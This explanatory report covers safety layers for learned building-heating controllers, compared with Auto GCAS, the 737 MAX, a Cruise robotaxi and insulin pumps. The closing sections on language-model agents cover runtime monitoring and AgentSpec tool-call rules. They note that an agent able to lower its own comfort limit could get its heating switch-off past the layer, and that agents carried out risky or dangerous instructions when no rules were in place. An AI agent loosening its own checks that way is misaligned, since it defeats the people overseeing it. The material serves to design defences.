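Adaptive comfort models would give a different limit. They relate the comfortable indoor temperature to recent outdoor temperatures, because people adjust their clothing and habits. In one that TU Delft quotes for Belgium and the Netherlands, the lower limit for 90% acceptance is 18.9 °C after several days at 0 °C, compared with 20 °C for a category II bedroom. Lowering the limit from 20 to 18.9 °C in the example room saves 5.5% of the heat. Shi and colleagues' much stricter violation target raised energy use in the Brussels house by 4.5%, so where the limit is set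 can matter as much as how strictly it is enforced.

### Air temperature, felt temperature and health

Most thermostats measure air temperature, but people also lose heat by radiation to cold walls and windows. According to TU Delft, air at 20 °C is warm enough if the surrounding surfaces are also at 20 °C. If the surfaces are at 17 °C, the air has to be at 22 °C, which would take another 0.4 kW in the example room. Walls and windows get colder in cold weather, so a limit on air temperature that works on a mild day may be too low on a freezing one.

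A layer can limit the operative temperature instead, which is a weighted average of the air and surface temperatures. Shi and Jones did this in an occupied Swiss house with underfloor heating:

felt temperature = (26 × air temperature + 9 × floor temperature) ÷ 35

With the air at 21 °C and the floor at 25 °C, this gives 22.0 °C. They took the weights from the residents' feedback rather than a general model. They also lowered the limit from 21.5 °C in dull weather to 19.5 °C in strong sunshine, because the residents wanted less heating then.

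Health needs to be considered separately from comfort, because older people, babies and people with heart or lung disease can be harmed by a room that a healthy adult would only find chilly. Fanger's model doesn't account for age or illness. The current international standard for the model, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), applies to "healthy men and women" and refers readers to another standard for people with special requirements.

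Kelvin-hours are a poor measure of this risk, because a low total can include a few very cold hours. Protecting someone vulnerable requires a minimum temperature that applies at every hour in the room that person uses.

### Enforcing someone else's limit

A limit can also be wrong for the occupants because somebody else chose it. If a landlord who pays for the heating sets a maximum of 19 °C, the safety layer will reject every request for more heat and record perfect compliance. The grid-request filter that Jüni and colleagues simulated could likewise put the operator's request ahead of the occupant's comfort.

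Something like this happened in Colorado on 30 August 2022, though with air conditioning and ordinary smart thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 customers of the utility Xcel Energy could not change their thermostats for hours on a day when temperatures passed 90 °F (32 °C). They had joined a voluntary programme that paid $100 for enrolling and $25 a year. KNSI's *22000 Colorado Xcel Energy customers lose control of thermostat* (2022) puts enrolment at about 45,600, so the lock affected roughly half the members.

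Xcel's customers could normally override the utility's settings, but not in an "energy emergency", according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). Xcel declared one because a power plant had failed during the heat. One customer told Denver7 that his thermostat was stuck at 78 or 79 °F (about 26 °C), and others reported indoor temperatures of up to 88 °F (31 °C).

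An Xcel vice president defended the lock, saying that customers had chosen to join and that the programme made the grid more reliable for everyone. The customer with the stuck thermostat said he had no idea that the utility could lock him out. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override, so they had no reason from past experience to expect it.

If every household can opt out during a shortage, the utility cannot count on the reduction in demand, and a blackout would leave people with no cooling at all. But accepting $25 a year is weak evidence that someone has agreed to sit in a house at 31 °C, especially if they are old or ill. The thermostats did what the utility intended, so better software would not have settled the dispute.

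In winter, a similar lock would affect the room more slowly. If a utility limited the example heat pump to 2 kW for four hours at −5 °C, the room would cool from 20 to 18.8 °C. Most healthy adults could put up with that for an evening, but it would be worse in a draughty house or one that was already cold.

### Overrides and learned preferences

The simplest remedy is to let the occupants change the limit. An override gives the controller information that no temperature sensor can supply, but a building that warms slowly takes time to respond. At 0 °C outside, the example room needs about two and a half hours at full power to warm from 20 to 21 °C. For comparison, REHVA, the federation of European heating and ventilation associations, describes example criteria under which personal systems at office desks should change the temperature by at least 0.5 K a minute. A small heater at the desk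 can also suit one person without overheating everyone else.

Overrides are incomplete evidence of what temperature people find comfortable. Someone who puts on a jumper instead of touching the thermostat may still be cold, and in a shared room the setting may reflect only the preference of whoever reached the thermostat first.

A controller could instead learn what each person wants. Cheung and colleagues recommend research on personal comfort models, which predict one individual's response from data collected in that person's surroundings. Tartarini recommends asking people whether they want to be warmer or cooler, because the answer shows how to adjust the heating. How warm they feel is a less reliable guide. In the database he used, only 54% of people who felt "slightly cool" wanted to be warmer.

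Learning the limit undermines a safety layer's main advantage, which is that it does not depend on anything learned. If the limit comes from a learned preference model, an error in that model can make the limit wrong too. People also choose temperatures for reasons other than comfort. A tenant who can't afford the bill may keep the house at 15 °C, and a system that learned from those settings would treat 15 °C as the tenant's preference. A learned preference should therefore move the limit only within a fixed range that never goes below the minimum for health.

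### A budget of permitted violation

Shi and Jones's controller lets the user set the permitted violation directly, rather than indirectly through a penalty weight. The user specifies a budget in Kelvin-hours per 15-minute step. A budget of 0.03 K h per step allows the room to be 0.12 K outside its limits on average.

The controller keeps a running total of the unspent budget, adding the allowance at each step and subtracting the actual violation. It then plans with an adjusted lower limit:

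planning limit = chosen limit + safety margin − relaxation

With the settings Shi and Jones used, each unused kelvin-hour of budget adds 1 K of relaxation, up to a cap. In the Swiss house, the cap allowed the planning limit to fall at most 0.5 K below the chosen limit. If the chosen limit is 21.5 °C and the margin is 0.3 K, the controller starts by planning for at least 21.8 °C. After about seven hours without a violation, 0.8 K h of budget is unused, and the controller lowers the planning limit to 21.0 °C. When the budget is used up, the limit returns to 21.8 °C.

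In the simulated Brussels house, the average violation closely matched the budget. Over the two weeks around the coldest day, it was 0.0198 K h per step with a budget of 0.02, and 0.0496 with a budget of 0.05. Results were similar with three other prediction models. In a simulated two-room apartment in Milan, the controller kept each room to its own budget although both shared a heat pump, so a household could set a stricter budget for the room of someone who feels the cold.

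The new controller used 32 to 36% less energy than the Brussels house's default controller, but little of that saving came from the budget. The default controller's target was 20.5 °C even when the house was empty, while the new one could let the temperature fall to 16 °C. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced energy use by only about 3%.

Shi and Jones then ran the controller in the Swiss house between March and May 2026. It sent water-temperature targets to a commercial heat pump, which kept its own controls. They compared it with the heat pump's default mode and with predictive control that used a penalty weight. The table gives the average number of degrees below the limit, counting hours without a violation as zero.

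| Controller | Days | Permitted average (K) | Actual average (K) | Average outdoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 6 | – | 0.01 | 8.1 °C |
| Budget 0.015 | 6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 6.3 °C |
| Budget 0.030 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 9.7 °C |
| Budget 0.050 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 12.6 °C |
| Penalty weight 50 | 2 | – | 0.02 | 4.8 °C |
| Penalty weight 5 | 2 | – | 0.06 | 4.8 °C |
| Penalty weight 1 | 2 | – | 0.21 | 6.6 °C |

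The two smaller budgets worked as intended. The largest was barely tested, because the weather was so mild that the house needed almost no heating for the last three days. Energy use also can't be compared fairly across the runs, because the weather differed. None of the runs included a severe cold spell. The residents' feedback shaped the temperature limit, but Shi and Jones do not report how the residents rated the three budgets.

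Unused Kelvin-hours in the budget never expire, which becomes a problem in longer use. After ten days without a violation, a budget of 0.03 leaves 28.8 K h unused. The controller could then hold the house half a degree below its limit for about three days before it began to tighten the limit again. During those three days, only the cap on relaxation would keep the controller from planning for a colder house. The buildup of unused Kelvin-hours resembles the accumulated error that made a PI controller overshoot after a night's shutdown. Letting them expire after a day or two would reduce the problem.

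A budget also can't correct a limit set at the wrong temperature. If someone needs 22 °C and the limit is 20 °C, even a budget of zero allows the room to be constantly 2 K too cold for them.

### Who should be able to change which limits?

Occupants should be able to change a limit when they are the ones who bear the consequences, can notice them and can easily reverse them. Comfort limits usually meet this test. Limits against frozen pipes and *Legionella* do not, because the damage can be severe, may affect other people and gives little warning. One reasonable division is:

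| Limit | Who sets it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment protection, freezing, hot-water temperature | Manufacturers, engineers and regulators | Qualified staff only |
| Minimum room temperature for health | Regulators or health authorities | Occupants or carers may raise it; landlords and utilities may not lower it |
| Comfort band and violation budget | Occupants | Occupants, at any time |
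| Reduction requested by the grid | Utility, on terms the occupants have accepted | Occupants may decline, except in emergencies defined beforehand |

Emergencies are the hardest case, since one household's override can affect its neighbours. A utility could keep most of the reduction in demand by locking thermostats for a stated maximum time and unlocking them in any home that crosses a health limit. In Colorado, that would have restored cooling to the hottest homes while other thermostats stayed locked. The utility would have to plan for a somewhat smaller and less certain reduction.

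The software should also apply an override to the limit, not directly to the equipment. If a family turns the heating off before a winter holiday, the layer should drop the comfort limit but keep enforcing the limit that prevents frozen pipes. If the "off" button bypassed the layer, the family would lose the freeze protection too.

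## Do safety layers work in aircraft, cars and medical devices?

Safety layers have worked in aircraft, most clearly in the F-16, where an automatic recovery system has saved pilots from flying into the ground. Two other protective functions, in the Boeing 737 MAX and a Cruise robotaxi, caused serious harm because they acted on wrong information. As far as the published accounts show, all three functions were programmed by engineers rather than learned. Human pilots were flying the F-16s and the 737s, so those cases are better evidence about safety layers than about learned controllers.

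### Five conditions

A safety layer needs a usable constraint model, trustworthy measurements, enough time to correct a mistake, a safe state it can reach, and some tolerance for small violations. Heating meets all five needs fairly well in ordinary weather.

| Condition | What helps in heating | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usable constraint model | One equation predicts the example room well | The model is wrong if the heat pump has lost capacity, which matters most in the cold |
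| Trustworthy measurements | Thermometers are cheap and simple | Many zones have only one, so a constant error goes unnoticed |
| Time to correct | The room cools by a few tenths of a degree an hour | Preparing for a cold spell can take many hours |
| Reachable safe state | An ordinary thermostat can usually keep the room warm | In extreme cold, even full power is too little |
| Tolerance for small violations | A room at 19.8 °C harms almost nobody | Frozen pipes and *Legionella* leave much less room for error |

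A mistaken correction also does little harm in heating, whereas in a vehicle it can kill someone. If the layer needlessly sets the heating to full power for an hour when it is 0 °C outside and 20 °C inside, the example room warms by 0.4 K and the owner pays for 4 kWh of extra heat.

### Learned cooling in an electric car

The system most similar to a learned heating controller is a learned controller for the heat pump in an electric car. The heat pump can use up to 40% of the battery's energy in extreme weather. In *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) developed a learner that searches for the most efficient amount of subcooling while the heat pump cools the cabin. Subcooling is how far the liquid refrigerant cools below the temperature at which it condensed. More subcooling lets each kilogram of refrigerant absorb more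 heat, but it also raises the pressure at the compressor, which must stay within a limit.

The search works as follows:

1. The learner starts from a setting that engineers know to be safe, then tries one slightly higher and one slightly lower to find out which direction raises the pressure.
2. A statistical model estimates the efficiency of every untried setting and how uncertain each estimate is.
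3. The learner next tries the most uncertain setting among those that could still turn out to be the best.
4. If that setting lies beyond the range tried so far, on the side where the pressure rises, the learner moves only a short step towards it. The step gets shorter as the pressure approaches its limit.
5. The search ends when the best setting stops changing or the pressure comes too close to the limit.

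The step length comes from a variant of the control barrier function that grows as the safety margin shrinks. The method needs no model of the heat pump, but it assumes that the pressure can be measured and that raising the setting either always increases the pressure or always decreases it.

In simulation, the best setting was 24 K and the pressure reached its limit at 25 K. The learner stopped at 23.7 K, where efficiency was 0.1% below the best possible, and never broke the limit. It needed 18 experiments. A random search needed 25 and a search guided only by uncertainty needed 22, and both broke the limit.

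In the next tests, reported in *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2026) put a real car on rollers in a climate chamber and compared the learner with the usual method, a table of settings that engineers tune by hand.

| Outdoor air | Pressure limit | Best setting | Setting that reaches the limit | Learner's choice | Learner's gap to best efficiency | Table's gap |
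|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C, 10% humidity | 1,900 kPa | 14.4 K | 21.2 K | 14.8 K | 0.4% | 2% |
| 35 °C, 10% humidity | 2,100 kPa | 14.4 K | 25.3 K | 15.3 K | 2% | 2% |
| 40 °C, 30% humidity | 2,300 kPa | 16.0 K | 24.0 K | 15.15 K | 1.3% | 0.44% |

The learner was clearly more efficient than the table in only one of the three tests. Its main benefit was saving engineering time. The whole process took 69% less time than the usual one, which requires a detailed simulation model.

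The learner kept the pressure within its limit every time, but these tests hardly challenged it. Every search started at 15 K, within 1 K of the best setting and at least 6 K below the setting at which the pressure would reach its limit. The first step up, to 18 K, was safe because of what the engineers already knew, as the learner had not yet determined which direction raised the pressure. In the second test it went on to 18.7 K, still far below the 25.3 K at which the pressure would reach its limit.

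Driving on a road would be harder. Each experiment took about five minutes because the learner had to wait for the system to settle. The learner distinguished situations only by outdoor temperature and humidity, so it could not detect that a car had stopped in traffic, where less air flows over the heat exchanger at the front and the pressure may rise. The reward used in the tests also gave no weight to passenger comfort, and the car's existing safety software handled the compressor's other limits. As in most of the field trials in buildings, the learner only chose a set point for ordinary controllers to follow.

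### A simple backup for a complex controller

Aerospace engineers use the term runtime assurance for a safety layer that monitors a system while it operates and steps in when necessary. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex main controller runs the system until a monitor switches control to a simple, trusted backup.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose an engineer has a fast program that nobody can prove correct and a slow one that has been proved correct. The computer runs the fast program and checks that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the computer uses the slow one. A separate component prevents the fast program from adding, changing or deleting items, so the final result is correct whatever the fast program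 does.

Control is harder, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. Simplex asks instead whether the backup could still recover after the command. If so, it lets the command through. This is a stricter test than checking whether the system is within its limits now. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid the wall. To be safe, the car needs

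distance to the wall ≥ speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

where the delay is the time before the brakes take hold. With braking of 8 m/s² and no delay, a car at 100 mph needs about 125 metres. The example room obeys the same logic before a cold spell, when it can be above 20 °C and still be too cold to get through the night.

The Boeing 777 has a backup of this kind, according to Sha, although neither its normal flight controller nor its secondary one is learned. The normal controller is complex and works well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses rules that Boeing developed for the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise, even while the normal one is flying it.

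Sha also describes a flight guidance system that is too complex to certify at the highest level of software safety. It sends its commands to an autopilot that is certified at that level. A learned heating controller that sends set points to an ordinary thermostat uses much the same arrangement, although a thermostat has had far less scrutiny than an autopilot.

Sometimes no trusted backup exists. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup can be unproven too, if the layer checks the backup's plans as the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this works because the layer accepts a new command only if the backup has found a complete safe plan for what follows. Otherwise, the layer carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks kept groups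 of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes proposed unsafe commands. The safety proof again assumes an accurate model.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio to pull up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

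Auto GCAS constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery started now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system starts the recovery, and it hands back control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a pull at five times the force of gravity. Because the manoeuvre is always the same, engineers could verify it in advance and pilots find it familiar.

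Auto GCAS has far less time to act than a heating controller, which could react an hour too late and the house would lose half a degree. To find out how late a recovery could start, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. These tests led to the rule that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the ground. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was losing at least 900 feet a second on average, or about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

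Auto GCAS can intervene this late because the other conditions are good. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, the mapped terrain doesn't move, and the safe state, a climb into open sky, is usually available. Even slight contact with the ground is unacceptable, so the buffer has to provide all the room for error.

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and only their third was to prevent collisions. Auto GCAS therefore does not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. It also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and so lose its protection.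 Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly with almost no harm; heating is much closer to that case.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page from one of the developers, credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. The count of rescues alone does not confirm the 98% figure, because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading Auto GCAS in spring 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*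 (2026).

The result with pilots is not a good guide to what would happen with a learned controller. Pilots already try to avoid the ground, so they rarely need the layer. A learned controller may come to rely on it, as some of the drones trained with a safety filter did. If the layer works 98% of the time, the expected number of failures is 0.24 if pilots need it 12 times and 20 if a learned controller needs it 1,000 times. Hobbs and colleagues also say that runtime assurance is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

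Learned controllers first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. They learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says that the company's work included extensive reinforcement learning. In September 2023 the controllers flew against a human pilot, and the jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024).

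DARPA (2023), the US military research agency running the programme, describes one protection: a safety pilot on board who could take over. The early flights produced no major problems but differed somewhat from the simulations. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says that the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights and practised defensive manoeuvres before trying offensive ones. The flights show that learned controllers can fly a fighter under close expert supervision. Because a pilot was ready to intervene, the flights are weak evidence that an automatic layer alone would be enough.

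### One false reading in the 737 MAX

Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack). MCAS measured this angle and moved the tailplane to push the nose down if it was too high. MCAS was a fixed rule with no learned parts, and it corrected a human pilot.

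Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor greatly overstated the plane's angle of attack, and the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in October 2019 that the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was reading about 21 degrees too high, after a repair shop had set it wrongly. The causes they listed included the dependence on one sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of MCAS from the pilots' manuals.

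The main problem was the wrong angle measurement, which MCAS could not detect, rather than the constraint model. Pushing the nose down would have been reasonable if the angle really had been that high. A heating layer with a thermometer that reads 1 K too high makes the same kind of mistake, but the occupant feels cold and has days to complain, while the pilots had minutes, close to the ground, with several false warnings sounding at once.

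*Complexity, Assurance, and Airplanes*, a blog post on aircraft software, noted that Boeing was replacing MCAS's single sensor with several. The version that the US Federal Aviation Administration approved in November 2020 compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilot can counter with the control column. These changes make MCAS more like Auto GCAS, which already did not act on failed inputs and let the pilot interrupt it.

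### A robotaxi that pulled over

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian, and one of the taxis then ran over her. The taxi stopped, then dragged her along the road while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by technical investigators.

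| Seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The robotaxi predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in the next lane hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
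| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A spinning wheel makes it slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

A machine-learning model in the driving system predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way by the time the robotaxi arrived, so the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane. California's rules of the road require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Koopman does not describe the pull-over as learned. It was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually a stop out of the way of traffic.

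The robotaxi was 6.6 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 18.4 mph (8.2 metres a second) when she entered its lane. By the braking formula above, it needed 4.2 metres to stop at a deceleration of 8 m/s², so it had to start braking in slightly under 0.3 seconds to avoid hitting her. It issued the braking command after 0.53 seconds. The technical investigators also concluded that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane.

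The dragging is a clearer failure of a protective function. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a real side impact, because a car blocking the road endangers others. But it depended on the car correctly identifying what it had hit, and the car had lost track of the pedestrian just before the collision. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could not detect her properly so close to the bodywork. A camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's.

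The technical investigators found no fault in the hardware or software, which had run as designed. They acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would have checked before driving on. Koopman cautions that the technical report is heavily redacted and that both reports may present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Two simpler checks, neither of which relied on recognising a person, worked better than the attempt to classify the collision. The first made the robotaxi brake before the impact because something was occupying the road ahead, even though the software was no longer reliably recognising a pedestrian. Later, the wheel-slip check ended a pull-over that might have continued for 100 feet.

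The car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, and the remote operators connected to it within five seconds of the collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation after a crash with a pedestrian could have avoided the dragging entirely. Koopman suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had pushed the designers to have the car move off quickly.

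California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. Cruise had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and Koopman considers that failure arguably the main reason its operations had to shut down. This makes the suspension weaker evidence about the technology.

### Painkillers and insulin

Medical pumps have long restricted patients, who act as controllers that nobody can verify. Sha describes a pump that lets people recovering from surgery press a button for more morphine. Too much could be lethal, so the pump has to be safe however often they press. These pumps usually enforce a minimum time between doses and a maximum total dose. They can check both limits exactly from their own records, much as a heating safety layer can enforce a limit on set points.

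The pump limits the dose, but the danger is the drug's effect on breathing, which varies from person to person. A dose that the pump allows can still endanger a frail patient. This is the same problem as a heating layer that keeps to the wrong temperature, but the consequences are far worse.

An automated insulin pump uses a glucose sensor under the skin to adjust doses for someone with diabetes. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which does damage over time and can become an emergency within hours if the insulin supply stops. Too much insulin can cause confusion, unconsciousness or death. The first automated pump that US regulators approved, in 2016, used an engineered feedback rule. A safety layer would have to do the same things if a learned rule replaced the engineered one.

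The main difficulty is that the pump can't take insulin back, and a dose continues to act for several hours. Suppose one unit eventually lowers a person's glucose by 2 mmol/L, and it should not fall below 3.9. Glucose is now 8 mmol/L, and 1.5 units from earlier doses have yet to act. If a learned controller proposes another unit, a layer that looks only a few minutes ahead will see nothing wrong, but glucose will end up at 3.0. A layer that counts the insulin still to act would require

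8 − 2 × (1.5 + new dose) ≥ 3.9

and so allow at most 0.55 units. (These figures are for illustration, and leave out meals and the glucose that the body itself produces.)

This safeguard depends on the constraint model having the right figure for how much each unit of insulin lowers glucose, and that figure changes from day to day. After exercise, each unit might lower glucose by 3 mmol/L. The dose that the layer approved would then bring it to 1.85, which is an emergency. Stopping the pump at once would not be enough, because the 1.5 units already given would bring it to 3.5 on their own. The person would have to eat something sugary, which the layer cannot provide. A false reading has a similar effect. If the sensor shows 8 when the true figure is 6.5, the approved dose leads to 2.4 even with the correct model.

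A wider margin helps up to a point. If the layer always assumed the stronger effect, it would refuse any new insulin in this example. On an ordinary day glucose would settle at 5, which is fine, but if the person ate without telling the pump, the refusal would leave their glucose too high. An insulin pump does harm if it errs for long in either direction, whereas the layer in a cold house can nearly always err on the side of more heat.

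Insulin dosing is therefore much harder than heating on the five conditions. A safety layer has hours to act, as in a house, but the pump can only lower glucose. A person's response to insulin is less predictable than a room's response to heat, the sensor can be wrong and lags behind blood glucose by several minutes, and a short violation can be dangerous. A layer can still enforce a maximum dose or stop delivery when glucose is falling, but it cannot guarantee a safe glucose level by itself.

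### Are safety layers dangerous in themselves?

One reading of the 737 MAX and Cruise accidents is that protective functions are themselves a hazard. Each adds a component that can act, and it is most likely to act in unusual situations, where its assumptions are least reliable. In both cases, it would have been safer for the function to do nothing. The Lion Air and Ethiopian aircraft were not close to stalling when MCAS first pushed the nose down, and the Cruise robotaxi had already stopped when it began to pull over.

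The other reading is that these particular functions had single points of failure, which better designs could have avoided with the equipment on board. MCAS relied on one sensor although a second was available. The pull-over relied on one classification of the collision and was not required to check for a person under the car.

The second reading fits the evidence better. Auto GCAS takes control more abruptly than MCAS did, yet it has saved lives. The main differences are that Auto GCAS checks its inputs and lets the pilot override it. If automatic control were itself the problem, neither Auto GCAS nor the revised MCAS, which still pushes the nose down automatically, should be acceptable.

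Every safety layer needs a safe way to fail, and finding one may be difficult. A robotaxi that always stayed put after a collision could block an ambulance. It could also leave its wheel on someone's leg, as the Cruise car did when it finally stopped. Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" need not minimise risk. Finding a safe way to fail is easier in heating, because handing control to an ordinary thermostat is nearly always safe.

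Adding sensors doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading on one in 100,000 one-hour flights. A function that relies on one sensor will act wrongly once in 100,000 hours. If the function needs two independent sensors to agree, it will act wrongly only when both fail on the same flight, about once in 10 billion hours. But the sensors will disagree about once in 50,000 hours, making the function unavailable.

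For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation standard of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Two sensors that fail independently would meet it. But if 1% of faults affect both sensors, for example because the same workshop set them both wrongly, the function acts wrongly about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the standard allows. Two thermometers on the same sunny wall of a house have the same problem, because the sun heats both.

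## Can a safety layer be built for a language-model agent?

A fixed safety layer can hold a language-model agent to any limit that software can check exactly, such as a minimum temperature, a spending cap or a list of permitted files. It is much less reliable at preventing harms that take judgement to recognise, such as leaking private information or giving misleading advice. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works towards a goal by calling tools. Each tool is software that does one job, such as changing a set point, sending an email or paying a bill.

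### Agents that operate buildings

Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026. Almost half were about producing building simulations. Only 15 were about control, and 12 of those used simulation alone. None of the 66 dealt with heat pumps. The reviewers judged no study ready for routine use, three close to it, and 63 suitable only for research. The best field evidence comes from one office, where a language model helped to choose set points for about seven and a half weeks, with people still involved, and energy use fell by 47.9%.

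The reviewers conclude that language models belong above the ordinary control loop, where they can read manuals, sort out inconsistent sensor names and suggest settings. They would leave the loop to conventional controllers, MPC or RL, partly because language models are slow. A language-model system for chillers took about two seconds per decision, which is fine for a choice made every 15 minutes but too slow for fast loops. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the findings about accuracy are probably out of date, but better models don't make up for the lack of field tests.

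Honeywell is already piloting an agent system at sites including a hotel in Dubai and a shopping mall in Singapore, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026). Customers can run it in manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override it. The article gives no results, so it is evidence only that people use such agents.

In the control prototypes, Neubauer and colleagues found no formal constraint layer between the language model's output and the equipment. They call for hard-coded fallback controllers, independent sensor watchdogs and software that enforces limits. All of these can work the same way whatever produces the command. Suppose an agent reads in a calendar that the occupants are away and switches off the example room's heat pump on a cold day. The projection layer would add back whatever heat the limit requires, as it would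 for a neural network. The rule that limits valve moves in the hotel that Ali and colleagues describe doesn't refer to the controller either. The software measures each permitted move from the last command carried out, whatever issued it. Nobody has tested those limits with a language model.

A language-model agent can have more ways to act than the learned controllers in this reference, which mostly had one or a few outputs. It might also be able to edit the heating schedule, message a contractor or change the comfort limit. If it can lower the limit from 20 to 15 °C, the safety layer will then accept its command to switch off the heating. The designer therefore has to put a check on every tool or withhold the tools that change the limits.

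### One rule, step by step

Software agents need the same kind of check on each call to a tool. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, developed a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and an action to enforce. Their example protects a bank account:

- trigger: a money transfer
- condition: the recipient is not a family member
- enforce: ask the user

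Suppose the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob.

1. The language model chooses the transfer tool and fills in the recipient and the amount.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before the tool runs, because the rule's trigger is a transfer.
3. A short program evaluates the condition, for example by looking up the recipient in a list of relatives.
4. If Bob is on the list, the transfer goes ahead. If he isn't, the agent pauses, and the money moves only if the user approves.

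A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action instead, or prompt the language model to reconsider. The last option returns the decision to the model that the rule is supposed to check, so it offers much weaker protection.

The rule's reliability depends on what its list contains. If the user's son and a new colleague are both called Bob, a program that compares names will allow a transfer to either, so it should compare account numbers.

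### How well do such rules work?

Wang and colleagues gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91.5%, consistent with the paper's claim of over 90%, if we exclude two categories in which the code never contained the relevant flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six would have interrupted a user unnecessarily.

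The researchers also tested an agent that controls a robot arm. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took one to three milliseconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards they then tested, so the results cover only hazards foreseen in advance.

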